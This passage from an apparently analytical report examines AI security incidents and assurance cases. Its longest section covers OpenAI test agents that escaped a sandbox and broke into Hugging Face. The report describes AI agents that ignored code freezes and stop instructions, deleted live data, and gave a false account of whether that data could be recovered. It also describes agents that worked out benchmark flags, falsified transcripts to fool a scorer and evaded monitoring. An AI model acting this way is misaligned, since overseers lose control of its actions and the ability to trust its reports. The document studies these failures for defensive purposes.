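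Human confirmation would not have caught the hidden recipient. In the sales office, a tool like this one would add the extra recipient after an employee had approved the reply. To support the claim that it sends only approved messages, the company would have to compare each approved message with what is actually sent, at a point the tool cannot alter.

In both incidents, users approved a product by name and the code behind the name later changed. Salesforce made much the same mistake with its lapsed domain. A company can guard against this by keeping the exact version it reviewed and reviewing every update before installing it. That would have stopped the mail tool if the reviewer had noticed one added line. But it would also delay security fixes, which arrive by the same route as malicious updates. For example, a programmer who had chosen to stay on version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q would have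 kept the tampered release.

An assurance case therefore needs a rule for updates to every component, including small tools that people don't usually think of as part of the AI system. An update to one of the email assistant's existing tools should reopen the case, just as adding a new tool does. But many extensions update automatically, and the owner may not find out until later.

### Ordinary flaws around the model

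Tens of thousands of McKinsey consultants use Lilli, the firm's internal AI platform, for strategy, research and client work. On 28 February 2026, an autonomous agent built by the security company CodeWall attacked the platform without any login details. It found 22 entry points that didn't require a login, then used SQL injection to gain full access to the live database. The attack did not depend on fooling a language model. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the attack took less than two hours.

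The agent could reach a database holding 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 confidential files and 57,000 user accounts, though it may have copied much less. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data beyond the researchers' test, and no misuse is known. Unlike in a laboratory demonstration, an outsider's program entered a working system full of client material.

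Wharton credits McKinsey with a quick response. Unlike prompt injection, both flaws have well-known, reliable fixes. An assurance case focused on the model's behaviour could have omitted both.

The agent could also change 95 of the system prompts that control how Lilli answers. An intruder who edited them could have slanted Lilli's advice across the whole firm without changing any code. This would also have damaged the assurance case, because any test of an assistant's behaviour applies to a particular system prompt. If an intruder can rewrite the prompt, nobody can rely on the earlier test results. Repeating the tests would reveal the change only if the testers used the live prompt. The case therefore needs a claim that nobody can change the prompt without approval, supported by access controls and a record of every edit.

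Wharton discusses Lilli alongside an even simpler failure at Sears Home Services. The researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three Sears databases open to anyone on the internet, without passwords or encryption. They contained 3.7 million customer chatbot transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings, some of which included hours of household noise from after the call ended. Sears secured the databases shortly after Fowler's report. Companies keep such records for training and quality checks, but keeping fewer of them is the easiest way to limit a leak of this kind.

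Criminals also exploit ordinary software flaws. On 8 November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that the hosting company NEAR AI uses to run models on its servers. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the intruder downloaded account details for about 100 users and retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system. NEAR AI fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials.

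The intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in "confidential mode". This mode uses confidential computing, which isolates a program in protected hardware so that the rest of the machine can't read its data. That isolation does little to stop an intruder who takes control through the protected program itself. The claim that nobody else can see a confidential request is therefore false, whether or not the intruder looked at any.

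Gateways, the programs through which companies send requests to several AI services, are particularly attractive targets because they often hold the keys to all of those services. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks in which criminals exploited exposed copies of the gateway LiteLLM, collected credentials and used the victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines is an old crime, but breaking into a gateway also made it possible to steal many keys at once.

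One company's breach can also expose another company's users. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that the second security incident at the model host Fireworks AI exposed some chats with the assistant in the note-taking product Notion. An assurance case for Notion's assistant would need evidence about Fireworks AI's security, which Notion could not easily check.

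### Secrets planted in prompts

Disclosures by researchers are poor evidence of how often attacks happen. Researchers choose well-known products, keep trying until something works, and usually publish after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Vendors' notices describe real intrusions, but only those that someone detected. A study by the industrial security company Dragos avoids some of these problems because its researchers planted bait and waited for real thieves to take it.

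Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports that Dragos seeded two million prompts with canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt had its own web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts, so the use of any token meant that someone had read the prompt containing it. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds that Dragos could trace each use to the exact prompt, model and privacy setting.

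Dragos found attackers stealing data from three inference providers, companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tested some of the keys within hours and tried to create accounts of their own. AWS eventually received tens of thousands of requests made with the stolen keys.

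Real customers were using the same providers, and Dragos concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied those customers' prompts too. That conclusion is a strong inference, but only the theft of the bait is well established.

In two of the breaches, some of the stolen prompts carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which a provider should not routinely store a prompt after processing it. KBY Technologies reports that, in the largest breach, some stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos therefore thinks the attackers copied requests as they arrived, possibly before any retention rule applied. If so, the attackers could have stolen prompts even though the provider kept its promise not to store them. The customer's assurance case would need a separate claim about who can read a prompt on its way to the model.

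Some prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, resellers who compete to handle requests at the lowest price recorded the prompts that passed through their machines. One reseller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers. Dragos also found a routing service that was passing some requests to the marketplace without telling customers, so a customer could have checked the named provider carefully and still had its prompts read by an unknown reseller.

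Evidence from web links is harder to interpret than evidence from logins. An automatic scanner might open links to check whether they are safe, but nobody has a legitimate reason to log in with a key from a customer's prompt. Systems at a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. However, somebody posted the link from one prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it on six devices. Because Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, it concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt.

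MiniMax, a Chinese lab, published a notice on 24 November in response to OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many providers. anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises the lab's explanation. MiniMax said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them, including addresses from requests marked for no retention. It said it had since disabled the mechanism on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. Such a log could contain a complete link without the rest of the prompt. Dragos has not confirmed that MiniMax is the lab it describes. If it is, the workplace chat would be weaker evidence that the lab kept whole prompts, but it would still be evidence that the lab kept part of a request despite a promise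 not to retain it.

OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Each endpoint is one provider's access point for one model. OpenRouter included some of the endpoints as a precaution, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers or confirmed that the three OpenRouter removed are the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter is also adapting Dragos's method so that it can run such tests continuously, and it will require validation before it restores an endpoint's status. This would link its privacy claims to monitoring after deployment, a link that Lee and colleagues found in few studies of AI safety cases.

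Planted secrets can show that a privacy claim is false, but if none are used, that is much weaker evidence that the claim is true. A thief who reads prompts for business information and ignores the keys would not be detected. The share of prompts stolen is also a poor guide to risk. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about one in ten thousand, but in the largest breach, the attackers took every prompt sent to the provider during the periods of theft. The share of providers breached would be more useful to a customer, though it might not hold for next year's providers.

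Together AI's *Security event* (2026) explains how an intruder obtained prompts that customers had submitted in June and July. According to Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, the company had collected samples of the prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. The intruder got in with a credential that one of Together AI's coding agents had published on GitHub while working on a different project. The downloaded samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

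## Case reports: damage done by agents with no attacker

In a no-attacker incident, an agent causes harm although nobody is trying to make it do so. At Together AI, a coding agent published a credential, and an intruder later used it. The most detailed accounts usually come from users who lost data. They saw the damage first-hand, but they had also given the agent its instructions and access, so they are partly describing their own mistakes.

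### Ignoring a rule

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a web app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs the code. Replit also hosted the app and its database of business contacts. Lemkin had worked with the agent for nine days, according to a press report reprinted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission, and then declared a code freeze, which barred all changes. When he came back, the agent had deleted the live database.

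Lemkin questioned the agent and posted its answers. According to SFist (2025), the agent admitted ignoring his rule that it must show him all changes before making them. Tom's Hardware reports that it also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the damage 95 out of 100. It falsely told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion because it had destroyed every version of the database. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work", and according to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback covers database changes.

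If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent's confession is not much better evidence than its false claim, because a language model produces both by generating plausible text. "Panicked" is what a person might write after such a mistake, but it doesn't explain why the agent ran the command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data while doing development work, and said this "should never be possible". He offered Lemkin a refund. Fortune (2025) lists the changes Masad announced: automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking live code. Planning-only mode lets users impose a freeze through a setting instead of asking the agent to observe one. Masad wrote that separating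 the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is plausible for development work, but an agent that a user gives access to production could still delete the wrong data there.

The OECD's online monitor of AI incidents uses machine-written summaries. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) adds that the agent fabricated data to cover up the error. It also wrongly calls the data loss permanent, so it is a weak source for the claim of a cover-up.

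In February 2026 an agent called OpenClaw broke a similar rule, probably for a different reason. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It reportedly deleted more than 200 (Çıtak, 2026, *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*). In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue explained that the size of her inbox had triggered compaction. This process shortens the earlier conversation to fit within the model's limit, and her instruction was lost when it ran.

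Yue's screenshot shows her sending four messages in about three minutes, the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. The loss of an earlier instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after these messages, and the screenshot doesn't show whether they reached the model in time. Yue was not certain of the cause either. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted all the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, but may have missed some.

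The same task had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but that inbox was never large enough to trigger compaction, so the test could not have revealed this fault. After the incident, the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved the approval requirement in its memory as a hard rule. A saved rule may survive compaction, but it works only if the model reads and follows it.

### Acting on the wrong target

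Alexey Grigorev (2026), in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives an unusually full account of his own incident. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering, and was using Anthropic's agent Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. He managed his cloud systems with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them and records what it manages in a "state file". Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. On the night of 26 February, this happened:

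1. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform behaved as if none of his systems existed and began to create duplicates.
2. He stopped it and asked Claude to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied his old Terraform files across for Claude to use as a comparison. Claude unpacked them, and the old state file, which listed the live course platform, replaced the new one.
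4. Claude wrote that it could not finish the deletions one by one and would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it.

The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups of two and a half years of coursework. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

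Fortune (2026) traced the incident to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the chain of events, but the missing file only led to duplicates, and the live platform was not in danger until the file came back. An engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. In this incident, the person and the agent made things worse together.

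Grigorev saw the command before it ran, so a rule requiring a human to approve every command would not have saved the database. He needed to see what the command would delete. He now reviews Terraform's planned changes and runs every destructive command himself. He also keeps backups outside Terraform's control and restores one every day to check that it works.

An agent can also send the wrong amount. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency to turn into $1 million and told it to make no mistakes. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave the agent's wallet 5% of the supply. In February 2026, an X user asked the agent for a small sum to treat an uncle's tetanus. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent tried to send about $300 in tokens but sent its entire holding, worth about $441,000.

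According to Pash, an earlier session had crashed before saving its memory. The new session had the agent's notes but no record of how many tokens it already owned. After buying a few more, it found about 52 million in the wallet, treated them all as the new purchase and sent them. Wang and colleagues appear to attribute the transfer instead to a token amount in the wrong unit. A cap on the size of each transfer would have prevented the loss in either case.

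The size of the loss is also unclear. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000. The recipient may have invented the uncle, but nobody was trying to trick the agent into giving away everything.

### Authority that nothing checks

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported that coding agents had been publishing their users' internal screenshots. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organisations, some showing customers' billing records or unreleased features. The developers had asked for before-and-after pictures of a change so that colleagues could review it. The agents were using GitHub's command-line tool, which, unlike its website, could not attach images, so they created public repositories, put the images there and linked to them from the private review.

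Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code in its lab. The agent concluded in its recorded reasoning that reviewers could not see images stored in a private repository, so it had to host them elsewhere. It could instead have told the developer that it could not attach them. At one software company, over a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a standard step within a week and uploaded more than a thousand screenshots and recordings.

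About 93% of the cases involved repositories under employees' personal accounts, where a company's own checks would not find them. Nobody has reported a theft, but anyone could have downloaded the images, so the statement in Heaton (2026), *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, that "nothing was stolen" may be too strong. Glow sells security products and benefits if the problem looks large, but its lab test at least shows how the leak happens.

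Wang and colleagues classify the screenshots as "unchecked authority", meaning an agent took a high-impact step for which a human process would have required a confirmation or a limit. Limits were missing in all five cases. Wang and colleagues use this label only when no other cause fits, so its frequency understates how often missing limits contribute.

| Case | What the model decided | What its access allowed | A limit that would have helped |
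|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | To run a destructive command during a freeze | Changes to live data during development work | Separate databases |
| OpenClaw | To delete old email in bulk | Deletion without approval | Permission to read email but not delete it |
| DataTalks.Club | To replace single deletions with one command | Deletion of live systems and their backups | A separate account for the live platform |
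| Lobstar Wilde | To treat its whole balance as a new purchase | Transfers of any size | A cap on each transfer |
| Screenshots | To publish images so that reviewers could see them | Creation of public repositories | Approval before anything becomes public |

None of these limits depends on the model making a better decision, and most are older than language models. They do have drawbacks. An assistant that can't delete email can't tidy an inbox, and a company can't easily set rules for its employees' personal GitHub accounts.

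The screenshot incident also fits another of the paper's causes, "goal overreach", in which an agent goes beyond its task to pursue its goal, because nobody had asked for a public repository. The clearest examples are agents that broke out of restricted test environments. Of the 27 incidents that Wang and colleagues put under this cause, 21 come from AI developers' own evaluations.

### A deletion blamed on an agent

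In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The story spread quickly, under headlines like Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. On 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) was already describing the claim as disputed.

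The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. A backup had then failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the series again and TV4 moved its launch to 2027. TV4's finding is better evidence than the first report because it came from an investigation, though TV4 has not published logs that would let outsiders check it.

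This incident looked much like the one at DataTalks.Club. In both, a person or program with enough access deleted the live copy, and the ordinary backups were no help. A news report that describes only the damage therefore can't establish that an agent caused it.

### Whether these are security incidents

Many people would call these incidents operator error. Grigorev wrote that the deletion was his fault, and Yue called hers a "rookie mistake". Tom's Hardware blamed the DataTalks.Club deletion on "improper supervision". When an administrator types the wrong command and a website goes down, companies usually call it an outage and don't involve the security team. Amazon similarly attributed a cloud outage to misconfigured access controls after press reports blamed its coding agent Kiro.

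There is also a good reason to keep the two kinds of event separate. Tests can be a fairer sample of what will happen in use when no attacker is looking for what the testers missed, but only if they include realistic conditions, which Yue's test inbox lacked.

An operator error can also be a security incident. Sears left its databases open by mistake, and that was still a security failure. The screenshots compromised the confidentiality of data, and the deletions damaged its integrity and availability. An attacker would also want the access that these agents misused. An agent that can empty an inbox by mistake could also be made to do it by a planted email.

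The hardest question in the dispute is what counts as acting without authority. All of these agents had technical permission for what they did, and Grigorev even let the destructive command run. But he had agreed to remove only some duplicates, not his live platform. It seems more sensible to ask whether the owner authorised the effect than whether the system accepted the command. By that test, the deletions and the screenshots are security incidents. The wallet transfer is the weakest case, because it closely resembles a person adding too many zeros to a payment.

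The choice affects what an assurance case covers. A claim that no outsider can make an agent leak or destroy data could have stayed true through all five incidents. The email assistant's case covers more, because its top claim includes innocent messages as well as hostile ones. But that claim concerns only text from outsiders, so it would not cover an assistant that put a confidential contract on a public website for a colleague to read.

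## Case report: the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The test measured how well models could attack software, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, so this was a no-attacker incident, although Hugging Face had to respond to it as a break-in.

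There are three first-hand accounts of the intrusion, from Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside inquiry. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were involved, and a detailed timeline followed on 29 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported on the outside inquiry, which OpenAI had invited. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Hugging Face knew most about its own servers and OpenAI about its internal systems, while the outside inquiry concentrated on the agents' messages and written reasoning.

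### Two months of warnings

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, sealed computing environments that control what the agents can reach. Many of these agents had no internet access but still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product. Many agents shared one login to the server.

OpenAI starts its narrative on 8 May, although its table of events lists a stray file that agents wrote to the Artifactory package server on 20 April. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and left a file behind. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own, which turned the server into a message board. By 26 May agents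 had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden access.

The next warnings came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. On 26 June, agents working on it gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to the benchmark. They saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

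A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then found an unauthorised account and scripts that could run commands. They took the server offline, started a fresh copy, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights and reported it to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC agents had internet access again.

The repair had fixed particular flaws but kept the design, in which agents could reach a shared server with internet access. Deleting the old board also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the board and the internet access existed, and its later reviews found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program it was not allowed to see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. According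 to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### From the sandbox to Hugging Face

When the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, stuck on an impossible task, used the package server to ask other agents for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. A later agent took over the first one's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to that later agent.

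The agents then moved outward:

- **9 July.** They took control of a benchmark application that somebody was running on the cloud service Modal, and used it as an outside base. Modal's own platform was not compromised.
- **10 July.** One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board.
- **11 July.** At about 04:40 UTC the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials. By about 16:00 another agent was running commands on a production server.
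- **12 July.** Agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines.
- **13 July.** They downloaded private source code and proposed a disguised change to one project, which nobody merged. Hugging Face then shut them out.

The figures that press reports repeat come from different organisations and count different things.

| Figure | Counted by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
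| About 1,200 agents | Wijk and colleagues | Agents that used the main message board from 8 to 13 July |
| Over 70,000 messages and files | Wijk and colleagues | That board alone, counting a file once even if agents posted it in thousands of pieces |
| About 700 agents | Wijk and colleagues | Agents that an AI classifier judged to have joined the attack or prepared for it |
| About 17,600 actions | Hugging Face | Actions that the company could recover from 9 to 13 July |
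| 41 production servers | OpenAI | Hugging Face machines on which agents ran code |

Hugging Face's count starts two days before any agent reached its production machines because the company rebuilt the sequence largely from logs recovered from the agents' outside base. The company also describes a single "agent" where the other accounts describe hundreds, understandably, because many agents were working through the same base. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face said most of the 17,600 actions failed, so the number is a better measure of the agents' persistence than of the damage they did.

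Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. It found that agents had accessed five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym, but found no access to other customer content. OpenAI adds that agents took four of Hugging Face's own code repositories and a large collection of passwords and keys, and that one agent copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. These statements are compatible because the repositories and keys belonged to Hugging Face, not its customers.

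The agents were cautious about destructive commands. Fortune reports that every one they sent to the cloud system used a setting that only simulates the result. But they were less careful about access, and created programs with full access to the machines those programs ran on.

Luck may have limited the damage too. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process killed the agents. Nothing in the three accounts suggests that anyone killed them to stop the attack.

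### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff then tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands. The staff had to switch to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which they ran on their own machines. An assurance case for a model should account for the harm done when its safeguards can't distinguish attackers from the people investigating them.

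OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company yet knew they were dealing with the same agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, in a timeline based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role in the intrusion while investigating a different problem. On 19 July its monitoring flagged odd activity in its own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. During the investigation, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already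 replaced two of them after the break-in. By the end of 20 July OpenAI had concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI took nine days from the first disclosure of Hugging Face's credentials to identify its own agents. It might have taken longer if other agents had not set off an alert inside OpenAI.

### Why the agents attacked

An agent proves it has solved an ExploitGym task by submitting a "flag", a hidden string it should be able to get only by breaking into the target program. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the specified weakness can't be used to break in. OpenAI found that no model had produced the correct flag for 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

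The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, which is more than the share nobody has solved. Both figures could be right if models sometimes obtained a flag without exploiting the specified weakness. The link between impossible tasks and the board is only a correlation, and confirming the cause would require a controlled replication.

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that getting solutions was mostly not their goal. Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, and one confirmed the method against a real flag. From then on, they could calculate the answer to any task.

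The agents expected to fail even if they submitted the flags they had calculated, so they held them back. The benchmark's paper had led them to believe that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags on the first night and received full marks.

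The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. A language model classified the agents' reasoning, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully. Most of the agents had both motives, so the finding changes the emphasis of the earlier accounts more than it contradicts them.

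The difference matters mostly to whoever designs the next test, since Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way. Hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account. But over 90% of the agents already active on the board joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human, and none that did. Because these agents often recognised a limit and crossed it anyway, a developer arguing that a model is trustworthy can't rely on tests showing that it recognises limits.

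### Records that agents altered

The agents tried to falsify their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them. Over several days they developed ways to make a transcript show false output, and eventually to make it show one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear cases in 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined. All the cases were small, obvious tests, such as printing a nonsense word. The agents also tried to erase earlier entries, apparently without success.

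OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the false output in the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. OpenAI may be referring to a separate log, or it may mean that the real record could still be recovered, since the steps an agent took to set up the false output appeared in its transcript. But a monitor that read only the later part of such a transcript would have been misled.

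In their reasoning, the agents almost always described these efforts as a way to fool an automated scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about their aims, but the logs can still mislead people, because anyone reading a falsified transcript sees the same false output as the scorer.

### The assumptions that failed

No assurance case for OpenAI's test environment is public, but one would have needed at least these five assumptions.

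| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation: agents under test cannot reach outside systems | Agents reached the internet through the package server, both before and after OpenAI rebuilt it |
| Shared services: agents on separate tasks cannot affect each other | One server let about 1,200 agents trade messages, tools and stolen credentials |
| Alerting: monitoring will reveal an escape | OpenAI did not connect any alert with Hugging Face until 20 July |
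| Escalation: staff will stop a test that becomes dangerous | Staff saw the message board in June and let the test continue |
| Logs: transcripts show what agents did | Some contained false output, and most lacked some activity |

Several of these failed together. Agents escaped the sandbox through the package server and also used it to tell each other about the escape route. Multiplying separate probability estimates for these two failures would have given a joint probability far too low, as it would have for EchoLeak.

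The number of agents also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. Among 20,000 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%, and on average two get out. If the agents can share what they find, one success may let all 20,000 out. A sandbox that held in a test with a few hundred agents could therefore fail in a run this large, even if the model and software are unchanged.

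The failure of escalation is the most troubling, because a tool had raised the alarm on 27 June and people had correctly identified what was going on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not see the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The responders were looking for an intruder, and a program doing something strange during a hacking test is easy to dismiss as part of the test.

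### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym, removed Artifactory from its research environment, and shut down the research model and others derived from it. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, so a flaw in one shared service should no longer be enough to let it escape. OpenAI is also training models not to access systems without authorisation, and using its own models to look for security flaws in the environment.

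The most direct answer to the June mistake is a new rule that makes pausing the default after a severe alert. In June, the responders needed a reason to stop the test. Automatic monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions during training and tests, and the goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of an alert. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

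OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its searches for such behaviour after studying this incident, so detecting it in hindsight is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next one. Monitoring that depends on candid reasoning would also be less effective against a model that had learned to write less candidly.

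OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software its customers use could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a hundredfold. That reduction would not be enough on its own to protect a test this size, because a hundredfold cut from 700 attackers would leave seven, and in July a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

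### The limits of the outside inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data began on 7 July. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's systems on 19 July was also out of scope, so the only public account of it is OpenAI's.

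OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the terms of the inquiry, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

They needed that access because the transcripts were far too long for people to read. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One of its summaries did not make clear that the disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators never caught it lying, but they are not confident they would have.

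The findings also changed as the data improved. After the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. The set they received on the third visit covered just over 90%, and they learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, its report would have missed the falsification.

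Some critics reject the word "independent" because OpenAI chose the dates, could delete material, and decides whether to invite the same people next time. The investigators partly concede the point, writing that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

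The findings vary in strength. The count of messages is solid because anyone with the data could repeat it. The account of the agents' motives is reasonably good. The negative findings, such as the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, are the weakest because they depend on a model having detected and reported everything relevant.

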